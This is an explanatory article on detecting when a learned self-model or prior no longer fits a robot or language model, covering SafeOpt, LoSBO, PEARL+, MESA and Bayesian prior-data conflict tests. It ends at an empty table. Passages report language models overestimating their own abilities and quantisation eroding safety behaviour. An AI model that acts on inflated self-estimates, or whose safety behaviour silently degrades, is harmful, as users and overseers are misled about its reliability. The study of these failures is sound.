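# Detecting when an AI system's learned self-model no longer fits

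## What a learned self-model is and how it goes out of date

A self-model is what a system has learned about its own body, abilities or behaviour and uses to predict the results of its actions. A robot arm needs one to find the joint angles that will bring its gripper to a cup. A language model needs some estimate of its chance of success to decide whether to attempt a task or decline it. Engineers can supply such knowledge by hand, for instance as equations for the robot's geometry, but many systems now learn it from data. The learned self-model describes the system as it was during training. If a link in the arm later bends, or a developer retrains or compresses the network, the system will keep using the old description unless something prompts a revision.

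Often nothing signals that a self-model has become false. It still produces predictions, and they can look as precise as before. Work on this problem is scattered across robotics, machine learning and Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertain knowledge as probabilities and updates them with data.

### Self-models in three kinds of system

The simplest case is a robot that learns the shape of its own body. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) moved a four-jointed arm through its range of motion in front of a single camera and collected 12,000 images with the matching joint angles. They used most of these to train a small neural network to predict whether the arm would occupy a given point in space at given joint angles. Planning software can then use the network to find joint angles that put the gripper on a target, or to reject a path on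 which the predicted arm would hit an obstacle. The network learned the arm's shape only from images of an intact arm, without any equations of geometry.

In a meta-learned controller the self-model is harder to see. Meta-learning means training on many tasks so that the system can learn a new one from little data. One well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting parameters θ from which a few small corrections are enough. Faced with a new task, the system takes a step of size α:

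φ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the new data, computed at θ)

The result φ is the set of parameters it uses for that task. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that θ acts as a prior, meaning what the system treats as probable before it sees the new data. A few steps cannot move the parameters far, so φ is a compromise between fitting the new data and staying near θ. For a linear model with squared error, the correspondence is exact, because a fixed number of steps from θ gives the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on θ. For deep networks it is approximate, because the steps may not end at the most probable parameters.

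A controller that starts from simulations of an undamaged robot carries assumptions about its body, even if it has no explicit model of that body. A recurrent network can also hold such assumptions in its weights and do the updating through changes in its activity, as *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes. Training on more varied bodies makes the assumptions less restrictive. The walking robot in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) uses a policy that chooses movements from recent sensor history. The policy was trained on simulated four-legged bodies that were intact or had lost one, two or all four limbs, and the robot kept functioning under three kinds of damage absent from that training. Its assumptions about its body still come from the bodies in the training set.

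A language model's self-model consists of its expectations about its own behaviour, such as whether it can solve a problem or whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects. These expectations affect its decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chances of success on tasks where failure was costly. Every model was overconfident. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and their poor choices came from overestimating their chances.

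It is less clear that these expectations are about the particular model that states them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour as with their own (0.25 and 0.27 on average), which suggests that the predictions reflect a generic picture of AI assistants. Such a picture can still serve as a prior, but it is a poor candidate for tracking a change in one specific model.

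### Why the self-model stays behind

Damage to a robot's body doesn't update its self-model, because the trained network's weights change only through training on new data. After Hu and colleagues fitted their robot arm with a bent link, the network's predicted images stopped matching the camera's until the researchers retrained it. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), a legged robot with a broken hind leg likewise kept using the self-model of its undamaged body until it relearned.

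Slow wear makes a self-model out of date, just as an accident does. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe how developers usually train a humanoid robot's policy offline, freeze it and deploy it for months or years, while parts wear out, sensors drift and technicians replace components. They treat the robot's model of its body as a separate component that needs its own updates.

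Controllers that adjust their behaviour directly, without a body model, have the same problem. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that many of them rely on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation from before the damage. *Learning Dynamical Systems from Multiple Sparse Datasets* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It derives a prior for a new dataset from earlier ones on the condition that the same mechanism generated them all, which is no longer true after damage.

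Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, is a less clear-cut case. It changes the weights, which hold both a language model's behaviour and its expectations about itself, so both may change, though not necessarily together. Blandfort and Pawar argue that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. Even when they fine-tuned models on records of those models' own behaviour, the training also changed the behaviour, and the result "partly describes the model it used to be". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a counterexample, an experiment in which models fine-tuned on insecure code went on to describe their code as insecure. Self-models may therefore lag after fine-tuning, but this should be checked rather than assumed.

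Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In its simplest form it rounds each weight to the nearest of a few levels, at most sixteen for 4 bits, without regard to what the model does. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated this on two small language models and compared accuracy on four-option questions with confidence, the average probability the model gave its chosen answer. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, was overconfident even before quantisation, with confidence 0.68 and accuracy 0.49. At 4 bits its accuracy fell to 0.35 while its confidence stayed at 0.68. At 3 bits its accuracy was 0.25, no better than guessing, but its confidence had risen to 0.77.

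That pattern does not always hold. The larger model's confidence did drop at 3 bits, from 0.91 to 0.62, though its accuracy dropped further, from 0.67 to 0.27. Neither model lost accuracy at 6 bits, so mild compression may leave nothing to detect. More refined quantisation methods also do less harm at 3 and 4 bits than plain rounding.

What people learn about a model at one precision can also fail to hold at another. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) used a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with roughly 5-bit weights to find the subject in which the model's confidence was the worst guide to its correctness, after adjusting for its ability in that subject. Cacioli then trained the 16-bit version to improve in that subject, but got no measurable gain. On identical questions, the adjusted measure ranked the four subjects quite differently for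 the two versions, because the 5-bit version measured as more able in arts and less able in the other three. A cruder measure, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, gave the same ranking for both. One model and four subjects are thin evidence, and nobody has tested whether the training would have worked if the weak subject had been identified at the same precision.

An operator who reruns a standard benchmark after quantising may see none of this. Earlier studies reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that 6 to 21% of test items answered without bias at full precision drew stereotyped answers at 3 bits. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by less than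 11% in the most resilient of the three models. Across 51 combinations of model and quantisation, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found that models that kept their quality did not reliably keep their safety behaviour.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prior predictive

We can describe all these cases in Bayesian terms, with g as the unknown fact about the system and y as the new observations.

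The prior, p(g), is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to possible values of g before it sees y. The likelihood or data model, p(y | g), is the assumed probability of each observation given the true value of g. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities after the data:

p(g | y) ∝ p(y | g) × p(g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities sum to one. That constant is the value at y of the prior predictive distribution:

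m(y) = ∫ p(y | g) p(g) dg

This is the distribution of data expected under the prior and the data model together. One can simulate it by repeatedly drawing a value of g from the prior and then drawing observations using that value.

A prior is outdated if it was learned before the system changed and no longer describes it. The word misspecification covers two ways a Bayesian model can fail, which Evans and Moshonov (2006) distinguish in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*. The data model may be wrong, so that the observations are surprising for every value of g. Or the data model may be sound, but the prior puts nearly all its probability on values of g that make the observations surprising. They call this second failure prior-data conflict. Enough data will eventually outweigh a bad prior, but no amount of data will correct a wrong data model.

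*It's not "prior-data conflict"*, a post on the Statistical Modeling Substack, objects to the term in its title. It argues that data alone cannot conflict with a prior, because the two can be compared only through the models that connect them to the quantity of interest. For example, a low reading from a robot's joint contradicts the belief that the motor is healthy only if the sensor is also assumed to be healthy.

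### A motor that has lost some of its strength

A motor's gain is the movement it produces per unit of command. Suppose a robot learned while intact that one motor's gain is close to 1.0, and its prior for the gain is a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation (sd) 0.05. Damage then weakens the motor. The robot takes five readings of the gain, each with independent noise of sd 0.10, and they average 0.80.

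With a normal prior and normal noise the posterior is also normal, and the calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the square of the sd. Precisions add:

prior precision = 1 / 0.05² = 400

precision of five readings = 5 / 0.10² = 500

posterior precision = 400 + 500 = 900, so the posterior sd = 1 / √900 = 0.033

The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the mean reading, weighted by precision:

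posterior mean = (400 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.80) / 900 = 0.889

| | Mean | Sd | Precision | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.000 | 0.050 | 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Five readings alone | 0.800 | 0.045 | 500 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Posterior | 0.889 | 0.033 | 900 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

The ranges for the prior and the readings do not overlap, and the posterior mean falls in the narrow gap between them. The posterior's range excludes both 1.0, where the prior was centred, and 0.80, where the readings were. The posterior probability that the gain is 0.80 or lower is about 0.4%. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) describes this as the general result when a normal prior conflicts with a normal likelihood, with the posterior falling between the two and consistent with neither.

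The posterior is also narrower than the prior. A person who expected 1.0 and kept reading 0.80 would probably become less sure of the gain, but the posterior sd depends only on the two precisions, not on the average of the readings. The sd would still be 0.033 if the five readings had averaged 1.0, matching the prior, or 0.20, which would give a posterior mean of 0.556. In *Bayesian Linear Regression*, Walter and Augustin (2009) point out that the variance in the normal model with known noise shrinks with every observation whether or not the prior and data agree, so it doesn't indicate when they conflict.

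The problem also occurs with distributions other than the normal. In another of Walter and Augustin's examples, the prior gives a category a probability of 0.25, with a weight equivalent to five observations. When ten new observations all fall into that category, the estimate rises to 0.75 and its variance falls from 1/32 to 3/256, so the system becomes more certain even though the data contradict its prior. Regression models that also estimate the noise level do become less certain, but a conflict over one coefficient widens the uncertainty about all of them. In a robot with several joints, that would suggest a problem without indicating where it is.

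More data would eventually improve the motor estimate. If further readings kept averaging 0.80, the posterior mean would come within 0.01 of that value after 71 more, or 76 in all. Until then, the robot would be acting on an overestimate. All of this assumes that the sensor is accurate.

Handling a case like this means answering four questions. The first is whether the data contradict the prior, or whether five readings from an intact motor could plausibly average 0.80. If the data do contradict it, the second is whether the error affects a decision. Evans and Moshonov separate these two questions because a detectable conflict can be too small to matter for the conclusion at hand. The third is what has changed, which could be the motor, the sensor, the load on the joint, or something else that the data model left out. The fourth is what the system or its operator should do, given that the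 old prior may be wrong about this one motor and still right about the rest of the machine.

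## How outdated priors lead to unsafe actions

Many systems use their uncertainty to decide whether an action is safe. They predict the result, subtract a margin for error and go ahead if the lower figure is acceptable. Both the prediction and the margin depend on the prior. If the prior no longer fits, the lower figure can be too high, and the system may take a dangerous action because it has calculated that the risk is small.

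Suppose the weakened motor's true gain is 0.80, and a certain load is safe to lift only with a gain of at least 0.82. The robot lifts a load if the posterior mean minus two standard deviations is above the required gain. After five readings, this lower bound is 0.889 − 2 × 0.033 ≈ 0.822, so the robot lifts a load that the motor is too weak to hold. Under the posterior, the probability of a gain below 0.82 is about 2%. Without the prior, the same five readings would have given a probability of about 67%. The danger was greater before the first reading, when the lower bound was 0.90 and the robot would have lifted any load that required a gain below 0.90.

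### How SafeOpt decides what to try

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) applies a rule of this kind to a whole range of possible actions. Engineers use it to tune systems, such as a robot's controller, through real trials when a bad setting could break something. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) examines what SafeOpt's safety depends on.

Let x be a setting and f(x) the performance it gives. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least h, a limit that the engineer chooses. The function f is unknown, so SafeOpt can only learn about it by trying settings and getting a noisy reading of each one's performance. It starts from at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe.

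The prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly normal. Its kernel, k(x, x′), gives the assumed covariance between the values at two settings. Common kernels have a length scale, roughly the distance over which values stay similar. With a long length scale, one good reading counts as evidence about a wide neighbourhood.

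After some trials the posterior mean and variance at a setting x are:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of readings, K holds the kernel values between the settings tried so far, k(x) holds those between the tried settings and x, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Because y appears in the first formula but not in the second, readings that contradict the prior do not widen the margin, as with the motor. Users can re-estimate the kernel's parameters during a run, but there are still few theoretical guarantees for doing so.

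Each round of SafeOpt then has four steps:

1. For every setting, compute the interval μ(x) ± β s(x) and keep only the part that overlaps with the intervals from earlier rounds. Call its lower end ℓ(x) and its upper end u(x).
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two settings and L is the most that f can change per unit of distance.
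3. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best one and those that might enlarge the set further if their performance turned out to be as high as u(x).
4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, record the reading and update the posterior.

SafeOpt therefore samples where uncertainty is high, but only inside the safe set. Its safety depends on ℓ(x) being below f(x). If ℓ(x) is too high near the edge of the set, the set will include unsafe settings, and SafeOpt may try them.

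The multiplier β is supposed to prevent this. With the right β, the true function stays inside all the intervals in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the user accepts. The formula for β adds a term for the noise and the data to B, an upper bound on the norm of f. The norm measures how large and how changeable f is relative to the kernel. For a function built as a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), it is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The user must therefore supply both the kernel and B before the first trial, and SafeOpt's guarantee fails if either is wrong.

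SafeOpt also assumes that f never changes. Its intervals never widen from one round to the next, and its safe set never loses a setting. If the machine is damaged halfway through, every setting SafeOpt has already accepted stays in the set.

### What happened with a wrong prior

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the formula for β with a shortcut, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The rigorous formulas in common use gave intervals so wide that SafeOpt could hardly explore.

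The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 to test whether a constant β is good enough. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and computed the intervals with the correct kernel and β = 2. On average, the true function fell outside the intervals at some point in 27% of cases. This rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

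They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. In the table, "unsafe" means that a run tried at least one setting below the limit h. Final performance is the distance from h to the best setting found, as a share of the distance from h to the function's maximum.

| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
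|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The guarantee is meant to hold for every function separately, with a failure rate of at most δ = 1%. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with the constant and 1,338 with the low value, B = 2.5. The failure rate for B = 2.5 was therefore 13 times the permitted level on that function, although its average across functions was only 0.859%. An average over many machines could hide the same problem.

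The correct value of B prevented all violations, but 30% of the runs never started. Doubling B raised the share that never started to 68%. An engineer who is unsure of the norm therefore can't just pick a very large B, because SafeOpt may then find nothing that meets its safety criterion.

A further experiment is closer to the case of an outdated prior. The researchers set the kernel's length scale to four times its true value, which assumes that performance changes much more gradually than it does. Safety violations occurred in 12.57% of runs. The paper doesn't specify which algorithm this figure describes, but it must be SafeOpt with the computed β, since the only other algorithm in the comparison doesn't use the kernel to judge safety. The exact rate is also in some doubt, because the paper reports 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, and the worst function can't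 have a lower rate than the average.

A length scale one fifth of the true value reduced performance more than the overlong one did. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference, so in these tests an error in the assumed smoothness mattered much more than an error in the kernel's type.

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, found the same pattern independently. With noise-free safety readings, SafeOpt had no violations when the kernel was right and B was at least the true norm. It had violations when B was too low or the length scale was three times too long. For much of the run in one 50-trial test with the overlong length scale, more than 30% of the settings tried so far were unsafe.

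In all these experiments the prior was wrong from the start and the function never changed. A robot whose prior dates from before an accident is in much the same position at its first trial afterwards. It may be worse off, because its list of known safe settings also dates from before the accident. The simulated runs all began from settings that were safe.

### Judging safety without the prior

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It keeps the Gaussian process for choosing which safe setting to try next, but takes no account of it when deciding which settings are safe. That decision uses only the latest reading y at setting x, the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the noise. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if:

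y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true performance at x is at least y − E, because the noise can't have added more than E. Moving to x′ can't lower it by more than L × d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least h. For example, if the safety limit is 0, the reading is 1.0, the noise is at most 0.2 and the slope is at most 2 per unit, then every setting within 0.4 units is safe. The safety guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, even if the kernel is wrong or the user adjusts β during the run to explore faster.

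In the main comparison, LoSBO had no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.90%, higher than any version of SafeOpt in the table. The lack of violations is unsurprising, because the researchers calculated the slope limit L from the true function, added 10%, and used noise with a known maximum. They did not test LoSBO with a slope limit that was too low, which is the mistake most likely to make it unsafe.

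Someone has to set these two limits. SafeOpt in its original form already needs L, so LoSBO replaces only B, with a limit on the noise. Engineers can interpret that limit more easily, but normally distributed noise has no maximum, so any finite E is only an approximation. Estimating L from trials is circular, because those trials would themselves have to be safe. Choosing a cautiously high L also slows exploration. Doubling it in the example above would halve the safe distance from 0.4 to 0.2 units, so the system would need more trials to cover the same range.

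The researchers suggest setting E to twice the largest possible noise. Safety doesn't require this, but with a smaller E, a safe setting near the limit can produce a reading below h, and an operator might respond with a costly emergency stop. The larger E avoids these false alarms but slows expansion.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee that it will eventually explore what it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck in some cases, though they saw none in their experiments. Both algorithms search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches around each tried setting without a grid, and the researchers ran it on functions with up to ten parameters.

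LoSBO solves only part of the problem for a machine that changes. A kernel learned before the damage can no longer make it unsafe, but an outdated slope limit, L, still can. If a bent link makes performance fall off more steeply, the old L will be too low. LoSBO also never removes settings from its safe set, so those it accepted based on old readings stay in.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable B from ordinary engineering knowledge, so SafeOpt and other methods that depend on B cannot ensure safety in practice. They are more hopeful about L, which could come from physics or a detailed simulation, but they say practitioners must judge this case by case. A simulation of the undamaged machine would be a poor source for L after damage.

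*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that still uses the norm but learns an overestimate of it from data, with statistical guarantees. In a toy example, the algorithm explored safely, while SafeOpt was either too cautious or tried unsafe settings, depending on its configuration. After damage, the estimate would have to use new trials of the damaged machine.

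Zhang and colleagues instead accept some violations and control their number. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score that rises with each unsafe trial and falls with each safe one. A higher score means a larger β and so more caution. If the score reaches a ceiling, the algorithm returns to the settings known to be safe at the start until the score drops. In the version for noise-free safety readings, the share of unsafe trials does not exceed the user's target, whatever the function looks like. With a target of 10%, at most 2 trials in 20 can be unsafe.

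Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film recommendation, among other tasks, and counted a film as "unsafe" if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. Two such films in 20 do little harm, but robot crashes at that rate would probably end the trials. The method also depends on having a fallback that is still safe, and a robot doesn't have one if its fallback movement uses the broken joint.

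### The first attempt after a change

While a meta-learned controller gathers its first experience of a new situation, it is acting on its prior.

In PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning method, for example, the controller takes as input the current state and a vector z that describes the task. PEARL infers z from recent experience, but at the start there is none, so it draws z at random from a standard normal prior and keeps it for the whole episode. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this leads to failure in three simulated tasks. In two, a walking robot had to reach a given speed or direction, and failure meant an "unhealthy" posture such as falling or slipping. In the third, a car had to merge onto a highway, and failure meant a crash.

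| Simulated task | PEARL, before adaptation | PEARL, after one episode | PEARL+, before adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 60.7% | 2.9% | about 0% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 33.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Highway merge | 27.48% | 0.86% | 0.04% |

PEARL adapted very quickly, and nearly all of its failures came before it had adapted. Standard training rewards only what the controller does once it has some data, so nothing in it discourages a disastrous first episode. PEARL+, which Wen and colleagues developed, adds a second term to the training objective:

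α × (expected reward when z comes from the prior)

The weight α sets how much the first episode counts. A separate network estimates the value of actions taken using only the prior, so this estimate doesn't interfere with the one PEARL uses after adaptation.

In a highway test, crash rates depended heavily on α. With α = 0, which amounts to ordinary PEARL, the controller crashed in 37.5% of first episodes and in none after adaptation. With α = 1, it crashed in 0.5% of first episodes and about 0% after adaptation. With α = 5, the first episodes were safe, but the controller no longer adapted properly and crashed 11.8% of the time afterwards. A controller can apparently rely so heavily on cautious default behaviour that it stops learning from new observations.

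PEARL+'s crash rate is less certain than the 0.04% suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate before adaptation on the same task is 0.86%, and it is 2.5% with the researchers' recommended setting of α = 0.1. All three rates are far below PEARL's, but only 0.04% meets the researchers' standard for a safe prior, which is at most 0.1%.

Wen and colleagues drew the highway tasks from stated ranges of traffic density and speed, and the robots' bodies did not change, so the experiment doesn't quite test an outdated prior. It shows that a first episode can be dangerous even when the new task resembles the training tasks. They give the example of a car whose factory settings serve as its prior, sold in a country where people drive differently. The results don't show how PEARL+ would perform with a failed motor.

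Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, simulated failed motors. Their method trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a violation later on. The robot follows its normal policy if the estimate is below a threshold, and switches to a recovery policy that steers towards lower risk if it is above. This safety rule also depends on a learned model, and damage can make the risk estimate wrong just as it can make a body model wrong.

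MESA first applies model-agnostic meta-learning to records from robots with different faults, so that the risk estimate is easy to correct. It then takes a few gradient steps on a smaller set of records from the newly damaged robot. Finally, the robot learns its task while the risk estimate continues to improve.

The researchers tested MESA on five simulated tasks. In two, a running robot had lost all power in one joint, and a violation meant its head or torso touched the ground. MESA reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, while performing the task about as well. It also did better than a network trained on all the records without meta-learning when joints kept 50 to 95% of their power, a case close to that of the weakened motor, although MESA's training data contained only complete failures. In two simple navigation tasks the advantage was small, probably because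 mostly the same actions were safe in every version.

MESA's drawback is that it needs data from the damaged robot. For each of the two running robots, the researchers collected 40,000 time steps of random actions without stopping when a violation occurred. About 2,400 of these steps (6%) were violations for one robot and 11,200 (28%) for the other. This does no harm in simulation, but a real robot would have to spend that share of its time with its head or torso on the ground before the protection was ready. For the first robot, a quarter of the data gave nearly the same results, but an eighth or less made performance worse.

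Neither PEARL+ nor MESA has been shown to protect a robot that has just broken a joint. PEARL+ protects the first episode but was not tested with a damaged body, while MESA handles a damaged body only after a phase in which nothing prevents violations. The most direct option is for the robot to notice that something has changed and slow down, which requires a way to detect a wrong prior, including one stored in a network's weights.

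### Evidence from real machines

All the failure rates above come from simulation. They show that a wrong prior can defeat these safety rules, but not how often it does so in practice. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with a constant β has worked on real robots. They conclude that it makes a system cautious in practice but doesn't guarantee that the system will never try an unsafe setting.

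*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to handle several safety limits at once and uses it to tune the steering controller of an autonomous car. The paper describes this as the first real-world use of an algorithm of this type. The result is good evidence that engineers can find usable limits on slope and noise for a working car, but it provides little evidence about whether those limits would still hold after a fault.

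On 15 November 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive flight control system went out of control at 230,000 feet, near Mach 5, and broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. It was the only X-15 with such a system, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA report. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour by simulating the aircraft and its original controller in detail.

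The accident is a warning against assuming that a controller is safe because it adapts, but it is not a documented case of an outdated prior. An aircraft with an adaptive controller can go out of control for many other reasons.

### When the prior keeps the system from learning

A wrong prior can also be harmful without being dangerous. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues trained simulated agents to move from the centre of a circle to a hidden goal on its edge (*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2021). During training the goal was always on one side, for example the left. They then moved it to another side and let the agents adapt.

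Each meta-trained agent's score compares it with an agent that learned the new task from scratch. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent ended up equally good, and 0 means it was no better than an untrained network. Model-agnostic meta-learning scored 0.80 when the reward rose steadily as the agent approached the goal, but 0.00 when the agent got a reward only close to the goal.

The agent failed because it searched only where goals had been during training. It never came near the new goal, so every reward was zero. This made every gradient zero, so its parameters did not change in five million simulated time steps. An agent without a prior would have done better because it would have wandered in other directions.

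Enough data will outweigh a bad prior only if the data come from places where the prior is wrong, and in the experiment the prior determined where the agent looked. A robot that has learned never to use a certain movement could likewise fail to discover that the movement has become its best option after damage. None of this is unsafe in itself. The agents in the experiment simply failed at their task, much like the SafeOpt runs that never started because B was too high.

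Two other methods, RL² and VariBAD, use recurrent networks whose weights normally stay fixed after training. They scored 0.05 and 0.03 on the same task. When Xiong and colleagues let all the weights keep changing, the scores rose to 0.42 and 0.29. VariBAD had been following the same path to the left, but once its weights began to change, it wandered and sometimes found the goal. The improvement depended partly on luck, and the study used only three random seeds per experiment.

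Someone must also recognise that a task lies outside the training range before switching on continued learning, as Xiong and colleagues point out. Leaving it on permanently avoids this problem, but in their tests it could temporarily reduce performance on familiar tasks, where the old prior was still right.

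## Testing whether new data contradict the prior

The weakened motor's five readings averaged 0.80, while the prior was centred on 1.0. The usual way to check whether an intact motor could plausibly have produced these readings is to compare them with the prior predictive distribution. A mismatch is evidence against the prior only if the data model is sound, so the data model needs checking first.

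### Checking the data model

In the motor's data model, each reading is the true gain plus independent normal noise with an sd of 0.10. Both of these sets of readings average 0.80:

- 0.71, 0.88, 0.76, 0.90, 0.75
- 0.98, 1.03, 0.99, 1.01, −0.01

In the first set, every reading is below 1.0, as expected from a weak motor. In the second, four readings look normal for an intact motor, and the sensor probably dropped out during the fifth. A test that used only the average would reject the prior for both sets.

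The scatter of the readings distinguishes them. It can be measured by summing the squared distances of the readings from their average and dividing by the noise variance, 0.01. If the data model is right, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, whatever the gain is. The first set gives 2.9, and a higher value would occur 58% of the time under the data model. The second set gives 82, and a value that high is practically impossible under the data model.

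The scatter can test the data model separately because its distribution doesn't depend on the gain, and so doesn't depend on the prior. Evans and Moshonov put this in general terms by splitting the joint probability of the data and the unknown g into three factors:

p(data, g) = p(data | T) × m(T) × p(g | T)

Here T is a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to g. For the motor, T is the average. The factor p(data | T) depends only on the data model, so it can show whether the data model fits. The factor m(T) is the prior predictive distribution of the summary, which can show whether the prior fits. The last factor is the posterior, from which the system draws its conclusions.

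Evans and Moshonov recommend working through the factors in that order. If the data model fails, they see no point in checking the prior. But they accept a data model that is only approximately right, because a large enough dataset will reveal deviations too small to matter.

The scatter test would miss a sensor that always reads 0.20 too low, because the readings would still scatter normally. An intact motor would then look like a weakened one, and no analysis of these five readings could tell the two apart. Distinguishing them would require outside information, such as a second sensor or a test on a motor whose gain is known.

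### Calculating how surprising the readings are

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed a general measure of surprise. As before, m is the prior predictive distribution. Let y be the observed data and Y a new dataset drawn from m. Box's tail probability is:

P( m(Y) ≤ m(y) )

The prior predictive p-value is the probability, under the model, of getting data at least as improbable as the data observed. A small value means that the prior or the data model fits poorly.

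Applied to the full list of readings, Box's measure combines their scatter with their average. For the first set of readings above, the scatter contributes 2.86 and the average contributes 8.89. Their sum, 11.75, has a tail probability of 0.038 under a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. If the robot took 100 readings with the same average and a typical amount of scatter, the tail probability would rise to about 0.15, even though the evidence against the prior would be stronger. This happens because random variation in the scatter of 100 readings is large enough to mask the average's contribution, which is the only part that concerns the prior.

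*A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows that, in the normal model, Box's tail probability on the full data behaves like a random number between 0 and 1 as the number of readings grows, whether the prior is right or wrong.

Evans and Moshonov avoid the problem by applying Box's measure only to a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is a quantity calculated from the data. It is sufficient if, once its value is known, the rest of the data has the same distribution for every value of the unknown. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it leaves out as much irrelevant detail as possible. The average of the readings meets both conditions when the noise is normal with a known sd. They prove that once a sufficient statistic is known, the distribution of the remaining details doesn't depend on the prior, so those details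 cannot show whether the prior is wrong.

For the motor, the average of five readings equals the true gain plus the average of five noise terms. The two sources of variation add:

predictive variance = 0.05² + 0.10² / 5 = 0.0045

predictive sd = √0.0045 = 0.067

z = (0.80 − 1.00) / 0.067 = −2.98

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(2.98)) ≈ 0.003

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the gain came from the prior, five readings would average at least this far from 1.0 in about one test in 350. So the readings contradict the prior if the sensor is accurate. The probability that the motor is intact is different from the p-value, because it also depends on how often motors fail.

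The calculation divides by the predictive sd of 0.067 because five noisy readings give only an estimate of the gain. Dividing by the prior's sd of 0.05 would give z = −4 and overstate the conflict.

The same method works for counts, such as the number of times a system succeeds at a task. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 0.2 and puts most of its probability below 0.5. Nine successes in ten trials give p = 0.0001, while one success in ten gives p = 0.74.

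The test needs an adjustment if the precision of the readings varies by chance. Evans and Moshonov describe an experiment in which a random draw decides which of two instruments takes the measurement. The choice of instrument carries no information about the unknown quantity, so they calculate the predictive distribution using only the noise of the instrument that took the reading. A robot that sometimes falls back on a coarser sensor should do the same. Evans and Moshonov also recommend plotting the predictive distribution with the observed value marked on it, instead of relying on the p-value alone.

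### How a wide prior or noisy readings hide damage

The motor's readings average 0.80 in every row of this table.

| Case | Prior sd | Noise sd | Readings | Predictive sd | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
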